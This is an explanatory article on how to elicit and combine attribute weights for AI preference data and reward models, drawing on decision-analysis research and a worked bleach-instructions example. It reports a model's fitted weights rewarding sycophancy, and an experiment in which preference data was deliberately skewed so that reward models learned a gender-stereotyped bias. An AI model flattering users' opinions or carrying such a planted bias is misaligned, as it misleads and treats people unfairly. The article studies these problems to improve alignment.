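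If labellers disagree mostly because their tastes differ, a method can raise agreement by removing those differences from the data. This happens when a developer applies one set of weights to every labeller's scores. Asking labellers for overall choices doesn't solve this problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed.

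Overall choices also don't show why annotators disagree. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a tired user who asks a chatbot for medical advice. Annotators may want the reply to be accurate, to refer the user to a doctor and to avoid causing alarm. Their choice of reply depends on how they rank these principles, but the choice alone doesn't reveal the ranking. After examining two safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues concluded that annotators have too much freedom in ranking principles and often use it arbitrarily.

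Attribute labels can therefore help a developer locate a disagreement. None of these studies had independent evidence of the labellers' values, which a researcher would need to establish whether attribute labels represent those values better than an overall choice does.

### Assigned weights and fitted weights

Once a response has a score on each attribute, a developer can either assign the weights or fit them to labellers' overall preferences. Suppose the developer of the bleach rubric assigns accuracy a weight of 0.5, but the labellers' choices imply 0.35. The two weights can differ without either being a mistake, because the first is based on what the developer wants to reward and the second on what the labellers actually rewarded, including any bias in their choices.

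Assigned weights are easy to inspect, but they may not have the intended influence if an AI judge scores some criteria more confidently than others. The developer must also know how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another, or have a language model work this out, for instance by comparing criteria in pairs.

Fitted weights avoid that requirement. Gaebler and colleagues, who fitted theirs to rankings, kept 89 of their 329 criteria, mostly because scores on these varied enough among the responses to be informative. The language model that scored the responses also read Anthropic's constitution and chose the best response to a prompt, then the best of those left, and so on until it had ranked them all. The researchers then looked for the weights that made these rankings most probable, using the Plackett–Luce model:

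P(response i is chosen next) = e^(R(i)) / Σ e^(R(j))

Here R is the weighted sum of a response's scores, and the sum in the denominator covers the responses not yet chosen. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being chosen first. The second then has a 73% chance of being chosen over the third, so the probability of the full ranking is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

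The researchers had about 800 rankings for each language model, which amount to roughly 3,200 successive choices, or 36 per weight. That exceeds Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per weight, although choices from the same ranking are not independent.

However, the rankings came from a model rather than from people, so the weights describe how that one model traded off the criteria while following a written constitution. Those trade-offs may differ from what users want or from what the constitution's writers meant. Using the same model to score and rank the answers could also hide errors. If it mistakes confident answers for accurate ones, it will give them high accuracy scores and high ranks, and the fitted weights will seem to explain the rankings well.

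Anthropic's constitution discourages sycophancy, which here means changing an assessment to suit the user's opinion, but the weight fitted to the rankings of Gemma, one of the three models, rewarded it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Some of Gemma's positive weight may be due to other qualities that sycophantic answers tend to have. The researchers could see the weight and change it. When they penalised sycophancy instead, the trained models' ratings of poems, arguments and mathematical solutions depended much less on whether the user claimed to like them. They also tried refitting the weights so that desirable behaviour couldn't have a negative weight, or undesirable behaviour a positive one.

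A fixed list of criteria can also stop a model from learning a bias in its preference data. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference data so that it increasingly favoured recommending stereotypically male jobs to men and female jobs to women. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric hardly changed. The rubric had a criterion for treating men and women differently, but none for which sex benefited, so the weights could hardly represent the stereotype. For the same reason, the weights would not be able to represent a legitimate concern that nobody had listed, as happened with the wrong attributes for images.

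Cao and colleagues fitted two sets of weights for each AI judge. The first set, which predicted the judge's own overall choices, showed that each judge had stable priorities but that these differed between judges. Weights fitted to separate halves of one judge's data agreed closely (a reliability of at least 0.91), while weights for different judges had an average correlation of 0.61.

The second set predicted reference labels from 17 data sources. People, AI models or benchmark designers had supplied the labels. Replacing 21 judges' overall choices with a weighted sum of their attribute judgments raised average agreement with these labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. The table shows the agreement percentages for four judges that the researchers also tested with other methods. For the second column, the judge read a rubric of six attributes and weighed them itself. For the last column, the researchers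 retrained the judge on all the labels.

| Judge | Own overall choice | Rubric of six attributes | Fitted weights, six attributes | Fitted weights, 87 attributes | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

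Six attributes provided most of the benefit, but finding the right six required analyzing all 87 for each data source. Fitted weights did better than retraining for all four judges when there were only 256 labels per source, but retraining did better for three of them when all the labels were used. Cao and colleagues suggest that a retrained judge can learn interactions between attributes, or priorities that vary with the question, which a single weighted sum cannot represent.

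These gains mean that the judges matched particular labels more closely, but labels from different sources conflicted. Longer responses tended to win in one source and lose in another, so weights fitted to one would be wrong for the other.

Some researchers fit a model and then report the influence of each attribute instead of its weight. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) did this for the explanations that language models give with their answers. It used SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among the attributes that produced it. This measure of influence, like the correlation for coherence in HelpSteer2, depends on both how much an attribute varies in the data and how much people care about it.

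A developer can also specify the desired level of each attribute instead of setting weights. In Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Steerable Pluralism*, a language model scores the candidate responses, and a formula selects the one whose scores are closest to a target profile. This suits attributes such as length, where more is not always better. But ordinary distance treats a 0.2 gap on accuracy as just as bad as a 0.2 gap on length, so it weights the attributes equally, possibly without anyone having chosen that.

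None of these methods has people judge how much an improvement on one attribute is worth in terms of another. A search of arXiv found no studies that used swing weighting on language model responses, and none of the studies described here used the trade-off method.

### Changing the question

Asking about attributes first is one way to change the question labellers answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed the question to make people's answers fit a learning algorithm's assumptions about them. Their participants compared short paths in a simple computer game, not AI responses. A vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal.

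An algorithm might assume that people prefer the path that earned more points, or it might assume that they prefer the path with less regret, meaning the one that comes closer to the best possible play. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. One path goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects three coins, scoring 0 points. The other goes three moves towards the goal and scores −3. The first path has more points, but it leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal, so it can end with 37 points at most. The second can still end with 40, so it has less regret.

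The researchers tried to move people towards each assumption in several ways:

| Change | People per group | Answers moved towards points earned? | Answers moved towards least regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant figure for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not significantly |

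The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The version meant to favour points earned asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the one meant to favour least regret asked which reflected "better decision-making".

These changes arguably improve the measurement. All the participants had learned the same points system, and the researchers stress that they were not trying to change what people valued. "Prefer" is ambiguous, and a more specific question makes clear which comparison people should make, much as swing weighting replaces a vague question about importance with one about specified improvements. Because the researchers knew the points system, they could also check what an algorithm learned from the answers. In most cases, the rewards it learned led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from people who had answered without any intervention.

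The other possibility is that such methods create the answers they are meant to elicit. Labellers who compare bleach instructions have no points system to report. If a developer trains them to add up accuracy, completeness and safety with fixed weights, an additive model will fit their choices well, but the fit will no longer be evidence that they value responses that way. A labeller who would have cared more about accuracy when a warning was missing may have learned to ignore that concern. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite research that treats preference labels as survey answers, which depend on the survey's design, rather than as observations of stable preferences.

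The first interpretation fits the game better, because participants had a definite reward to apply. When labellers judge AI responses, a clearer question can help them express a view of the trade-off they already hold, but if they have no settled view, the question may partly shape the one they give.

Two results call for caution even under the first interpretation. Training people in the same game to prefer more points made their answers conform better to that preference, yet the algorithm learned worse rewards from those answers than from the answers of untrained people. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers reworded the question to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift in people's answers was towards least regret, which a different question was meant to encourage.

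## How could a preference-data project use these findings?

A project that collects preferences about AI responses could combine several methods and use each one to check another. The table gives one sequence of nine steps and the support for each. None of the studies described so far tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a few attributes that don't overlap | Experiments with people on the splitting bias; for AI rubrics, the arithmetic of duplicate criteria |
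| 2. Fix the worst and best level of each attribute, and show a sample response at each | Experiments with people on range insensitivity; the sample responses are inference |
| 3. Score responses on each attribute | Experiments with people, a few of them on AI outputs, and tests with AI judges, with mixed results |
| 4. Ask swing questions | Experiments with people, none about AI responses |
| 5. Cross-check with trade-off questions and with choices in which attributes conflict | Experiments with people, which show that methods distort answers differently; combining them for AI data is inference |
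| 6. Repeat a share of the questions later | Experiments with people, including a small one on AI responses |
| 7. Return conflicts to the respondent | Weak evidence from people; one test of a language model revising its own comparisons |
| 8. Store weights as intervals | Mathematics and case studies with people; using intervals in AI training is inference |
| 9. Ask again when the spread of responses changes | Arithmetic, and experiments in which people adjusted too little; the application to training is inference |

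### One labeller's answers

Suppose the developer in the bleach example starts with five attributes: accuracy, completeness, useful detail, safety and number of warnings. Useful detail repeats completeness, and number of warnings repeats safety, so the developer keeps only accuracy, completeness and safety. The developer also discards any response that recommends adding ammonia.

A labeller then sees both ends of each range: 60% and 100% of statements correct, two and ten useful steps, and three and five warnings. Few people can picture an answer that is 60% accurate, so the developer shows one with its errors marked, next to an otherwise identical version that is fully accurate. In the crayfish study, Sahlin and colleagues let their expert help define realistic levels, and their software showed short descriptions instead of numbers.

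Different people can score the responses and weight the attributes. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, experts usually estimate how well the options perform, and decision makers supply the weights. Someone who knows household chemicals could check the facts and count the warnings, while the labeller says how much each improvement matters.

The labeller answers the swing questions by giving 100 points to the improvement in accuracy, 80 to completeness and 50 to safety. The trade-off questions lower the accuracy of a fully accurate response, and the labeller stops at 84% for completeness and at 80% for safety. The trade-off answers make completeness worth 0.6 times as much as accuracy, and safety 0.5 times as much.

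The labeller also chooses between whole responses in six pairs. The developer has edited each pair so that the responses differ on only two attributes. In four pairs, one response covers four more steps and the other is more accurate by 10, 12, 14 or 16 percentage points. The labeller picks the more complete response when the accuracy lead is 10 or 12 points, and the more accurate one when it is 14 or 16. Four steps are half of the completeness range and 12 points are 0.3 of the accuracy range, so someone who values them equally has a ratio of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. For 14 points the ratio would be 0.7, so the labeller's ratio is between 0.6 and 0.7. In the last two pairs, the labeller prefers one extra warning to 8 points of accuracy but not to 12, which puts the ratio for safety between 0.4 and 0.6.

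| Source | Completeness relative to accuracy | Safety relative to accuracy | Weights for accuracy, completeness and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing questions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.43, 0.35, 0.22 |
| Trade-off questions | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.48, 0.29, 0.24 |
| Choices between responses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 (from the midpoints) |

Six choices are only a rough check, because people often change their answers when two options are close. A real project would use more pairs and show some of them twice.

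Two weeks later, before getting any feedback, the labeller answers some of the questions again, so that any changes reflect the labeller's own consistency. The labeller makes the same choices but now gives safety 40 points instead of 50.

The developer then shows the labeller where the answers conflict. Giving completeness 80 points implies that four more steps are worth 16 points of accuracy, but the trade-off answer makes them worth 12, and the labeller chose the more accurate response when it led by 14 points. The labeller decides that 80 was too high, lowers it to 70 and keeps the trade-off answer. The labeller can't decide between 40 and 50 for safety, so the developer records both. The developer also saves the original answers to check later how much the feedback changed them.

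### Weights as intervals

The labeller's final answers make completeness worth 0.6 to 0.7 times as much as accuracy, and safety 0.4 to 0.5 times as much. Call these ratios c and s. Since the weights sum to 1,

w(accuracy) = 1/(1 + c + s)

This weight ranges from 1/2.2 = 0.45, when both ratios are at their highest, to 1/2.0 = 0.50, when both are at their lowest. Similar calculations give ranges of 0.29 to 0.33 for completeness and 0.19 to 0.24 for safety.

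Preference programming is a family of methods for making decisions with such intervals. According to Salo and Hämäläinen's *Preference Programming*, these methods accept incomplete information about preferences, recommend options by looking for dominance, and let people refine their answers in stages. *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements* extended SMART to accept ranges as answers. *Decision Support by Interval SMART/SWING* (Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Salo, 2005) did the same for swing weighting and let any attribute serve as the reference.

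To compare two responses, the developer calculates the difference between their scores at each extreme of the ratios. In the original comparison, response A leads response B by

(0.5 − 0.25c − 0.5s)/(1 + c + s)

A's lead is 0.075 when both ratios are at their lowest and 0.034 when both are at their highest. A is therefore better under all the weights the labeller's answers allow, so the developer doesn't need a more exact answer to rank this pair.

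Suppose response D is 87% accurate, with ten steps and four warnings. A scores about 0.01 higher than D if c is 0.6 and about 0.01 lower if c is 0.7, so the intervals don't determine which response ranks higher. Both responses give four warnings, so a more precise weight for safety would not help. The developer could ask more questions about steps and accuracy, have the labeller compare A and D directly, or record the pair as a near tie.

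The project should compare responses under the same weights, because their separate score ranges can overlap even when one response is better whatever the weights. For example, A scores between 0.727 and 0.750, and a worse response that differed from A only in being 99% accurate would score between 0.716 and 0.738.

Intervals may rule out some options without identifying a single best one. The crayfish analysis, which also allowed for uncertainty about whether any crayfish were left, at first ruled out only two of the six possible actions. Sahlin and colleagues could rule out a third action when they repeated the comparison under specific assumptions about whether crayfish were present and the chance of detecting them.

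An interval also covers only the disagreement among a person's own answers, not any error that all of them share.

The final step comes when training changes the responses. If every response is now at least 80% accurate and the developer rescales accuracy to the new range, both ratios should double, which lowers the weight of accuracy to between 0.29 and 0.33. The developer can make this correction immediately, then ask a few labellers swing questions about the new range. Completeness should now get the most points. If a labeller still gives accuracy 100 points and completeness 70, their choices between responses can help explain why. If four steps of completeness are still worth 12 to 14 points of accuracy in those choices, the labeller's values haven't changed, and they probably ignored the new range when answering the swing question.

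### Does interaction improve the answers?

The protocol assumes that people give better answers once they have learned the method and seen their conflicts. Pöyhönen considered interaction the main direction for future research but had little evidence that it worked. In one set of experiments, people learned about the weighting method before the researchers changed the structure of the value tree or the attribute ranges. The results suggested that greater awareness can reduce the biases, but the groups were small, and Pöyhönen called the findings "very preliminary". In another experiment, preference programming helped groups structure their discussions of traffic plans for Helsinki, but two ways of guiding the groups produced no clear difference.

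Later studies of training are also inconclusive: Hämäläinen and Alaja's had little success with local residents, and Anderson and Clemen's involved only two managers.

Pöyhönen recommends using these methods only with an analyst who knows their weak points and can guide people through consistency checks. In the thesis, Pöyhönen even questions whether the methods ever describe people's preferences reliably without such help, and adds that nobody yet knew whether an analyst was enough to prevent the biases. Sahlin and colleagues also recommend a facilitator, because their expert found it hard to compare gambles even after an introduction.

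Online studies without an analyst give some support to Pöyhönen's doubt. *Recommendations for online elicitation of swing weights from citizens in environmental decision-making* (Aubert, Esculier and Lienert, 2020) reports a study in which 298 people in the Paris region answered swing questions about future wastewater systems. Only 12% followed the procedure, and their weights differed significantly from the others'. Some of that difference may exist because people who follow instructions differ from those who don't, but a developer who didn't check who followed the procedure would still mostly be using answers to a different question from the one intended.

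A later survey tested something close to steps 4, 5 and 7. In *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?* (Aubert, Schmid and Lienert, 2023), 769 people in Switzerland used a redesigned interface to weight ten objectives for wastewater management. Of these, 372 answered both swing and trade-off questions, saw the two sets of weights together and could revise them. The others answered only swing questions. Some people in each group used a version designed as a game.

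The comparison of weights slightly improved people's knowledge of wastewater but did not clearly help them form preferences. It also made the survey more demanding. The median time ranged from 42 minutes for the plain version without the comparison to 65 minutes for the game with it. Only 24% of those who started the longest version finished it, although a server failure caused some of the dropouts.

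People who saw the comparison were also more likely to weight all ten objectives almost equally. Thirty-four of the 372 (9%) did so, compared with two of the other 397 (0.5%). In Aubert and colleagues' regression, the comparison was not a good predictor of such patterns, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Equal weights may have been the easiest way to remove the conflict.

A labelling project can make the task easier by using three attributes instead of ten. Aubert and colleagues also suggest asking people for simple statements about their preferences instead of new numbers. For example, a labeller could say whether improving completeness from worst to best is worth more than improving safety from worst to best. The developer should have an analyst present for at least the first sessions and check whether people switch to equal weights after feedback.

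The questions may help to form the preferences they are meant to measure, so some revisions may not be corrections. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most analysts treat weighting as constructing preferences rather than discovering them. In the Paris survey, Aubert and colleagues found that more participants strengthened an existing opinion than changed one, but most were uncertain of their answers.

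This objection applies to quick choices too, because a labeller who compares two responses in a minute may be forming a preference on the spot. The objection does mean that weights partly reflect the procedure. The developer can measure this effect by varying question order and starting points between labellers. If the final weights depend on either, the intervals should be wide enough to cover the difference.

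### Combining the weights of several people

Pöyhönen warns that average weights may not match anyone's opinion. Suppose two labellers both give safety a weight of 0.2, but one gives accuracy 0.7 and completeness 0.1, while the other gives accuracy 0.1 and completeness 0.7. The table scores three responses that give the same number of warnings. It leaves out safety, which adds the same amount to every score.

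| Response | First labeller | Second labeller | Average weights (0.4 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% accurate, 2 steps | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 60% accurate, 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 80% accurate, 7 steps | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The third response scores highest under the average weights, although both labellers rank it second. It may be a fair compromise, but a model trained to produce it has not learned what either labeller wants most.

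The developer can keep each person's weights and look for pairs of responses that everyone's weights rank in the same order. Those pairs can go into a common dataset even if people disagree about the weights. For the other pairs, the developer has to decide whose priorities count or let users set their own. More data would describe the disagreement more precisely, but the developer would still have to make that choice.

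A group can also combine its members' views through discussion. In *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, Pape (2020) proposes a way to choose what to discuss. Each option gets an interval from its lowest individual score to its highest, and the group first discusses the options whose agreed scores are most likely to rule out other options. This saves time because the group can leave many disagreements unresolved. A team writing a rubric could discuss only the weights that change which responses win.

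However, a group that reaches agreement may have done so by ignoring some of its members. At a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office, participants saw the median of their individual scores and adopted it for 31 of 35 options, which Pape attributes to anchoring. Even without a median on display, people with views close to those of others tend to have far more influence. Pape predicts the outcome of a discussion with a formula in which a person's influence is proportional to

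Σ e^(−|own score − other person's score|)

with the sum taken over the other members. If three people give an option 60, 61 and 70 points, the third has only about 0.02% of the influence. Pape does not recommend the formula where somebody can show that an extreme view is correct, or has more authority or recognised expertise. But few labellers can prove that a warning is worth 10 points of accuracy, so a minority's view could easily disappear. The developer should therefore collect individual weights first and keep them after any discussion.

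### A careful sample alongside cheap comparisons

The main practical objection is the time and work the protocol requires. If 60 labellers each spend 45 minutes on it, the total is 45 hours. In the image study by Collins and colleagues, one overall comparison took 53 seconds, so labellers could make about 3,000 comparisons in the same time. That is a small loss for a project that collects a million, though this estimate leaves out the analyst's time and the edited responses.

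Collecting more comparisons reduces only random error. If labellers' quick choices give accuracy a weight of 0.6 when their considered answers would give it 0.5, the estimate from a million quick choices will still be very close to 0.6. If considered weights vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average from 60 careful respondents has a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to detect the gap of 0.1.

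The objection is stronger if weights differ between tasks. Repeating the protocol for 50 kinds of prompt would take 2,250 hours, enough time to collect about 150,000 comparisons. A project on that scale would have to reserve the protocol for tasks where a wrong trade-off does the most damage, such as medical or safety advice.

Better selection of pairs could reduce the number of comparisons a project needs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items with known values. Their method, which pairs items whose comparison is hard to predict, used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with the Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. The simulated judges made only random errors, so these results do not show that the method would correct a bias that real labellers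 share.

A sensible approach is to question a small sample of people carefully to set or audit the weights, and to use bulk data for everything else. If the sample sets the weights, the developer collects attribute scores in bulk, from people or AI judges, and combines them with the sample's weight intervals. This works only if the list of attributes is complete.

Auditing is the safer first step, because the bulk comparisons can still capture things that nobody listed. The developer trains an ordinary reward model on those comparisons, then tests it on edited pairs like the ones the labeller saw. The labeller was willing to give up 12 to 14 points of accuracy for four more steps. If the reward model scores the two responses equally only when the one with fewer steps is 20 points more accurate, it gives as much weight to the full improvement in completeness as to the full improvement in accuracy.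 One possible cause is that longer responses usually won in the training data. The developer could then collect more comparisons in which the longer response is not the more complete one, and repeat the audit.

An experiment with known values could test whether splitting the budget is worthwhile. Labellers would apply a fixed set of values, as in the ski-trip experiments. One team would spend its whole budget on quick comparisons, and another would split an equal budget between quick comparisons and the protocol. The protocol would be worth its cost only if the second team's reward model came closer to the known trade-offs. Some of the second team's labellers should answer all the questions without being shown where their answers conflict, to test whether feedback improves the weights or merely makes them more equal.

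People's own values need a different test, because there are no known correct answers to compare against. Researchers could train two reward models on equal budgets, one with the audit and one without, and find pairs of responses that the models rank differently. New participants would judge these pairs with the differences pointed out, answer trade-off questions about the same attributes, and do both again two weeks later. Testing against quick choices alone would favour the model trained only on quick choices. The audit would have proved useful if the model trained with it better matched the judgments that participants still held after two weeks, on both kinds of question.
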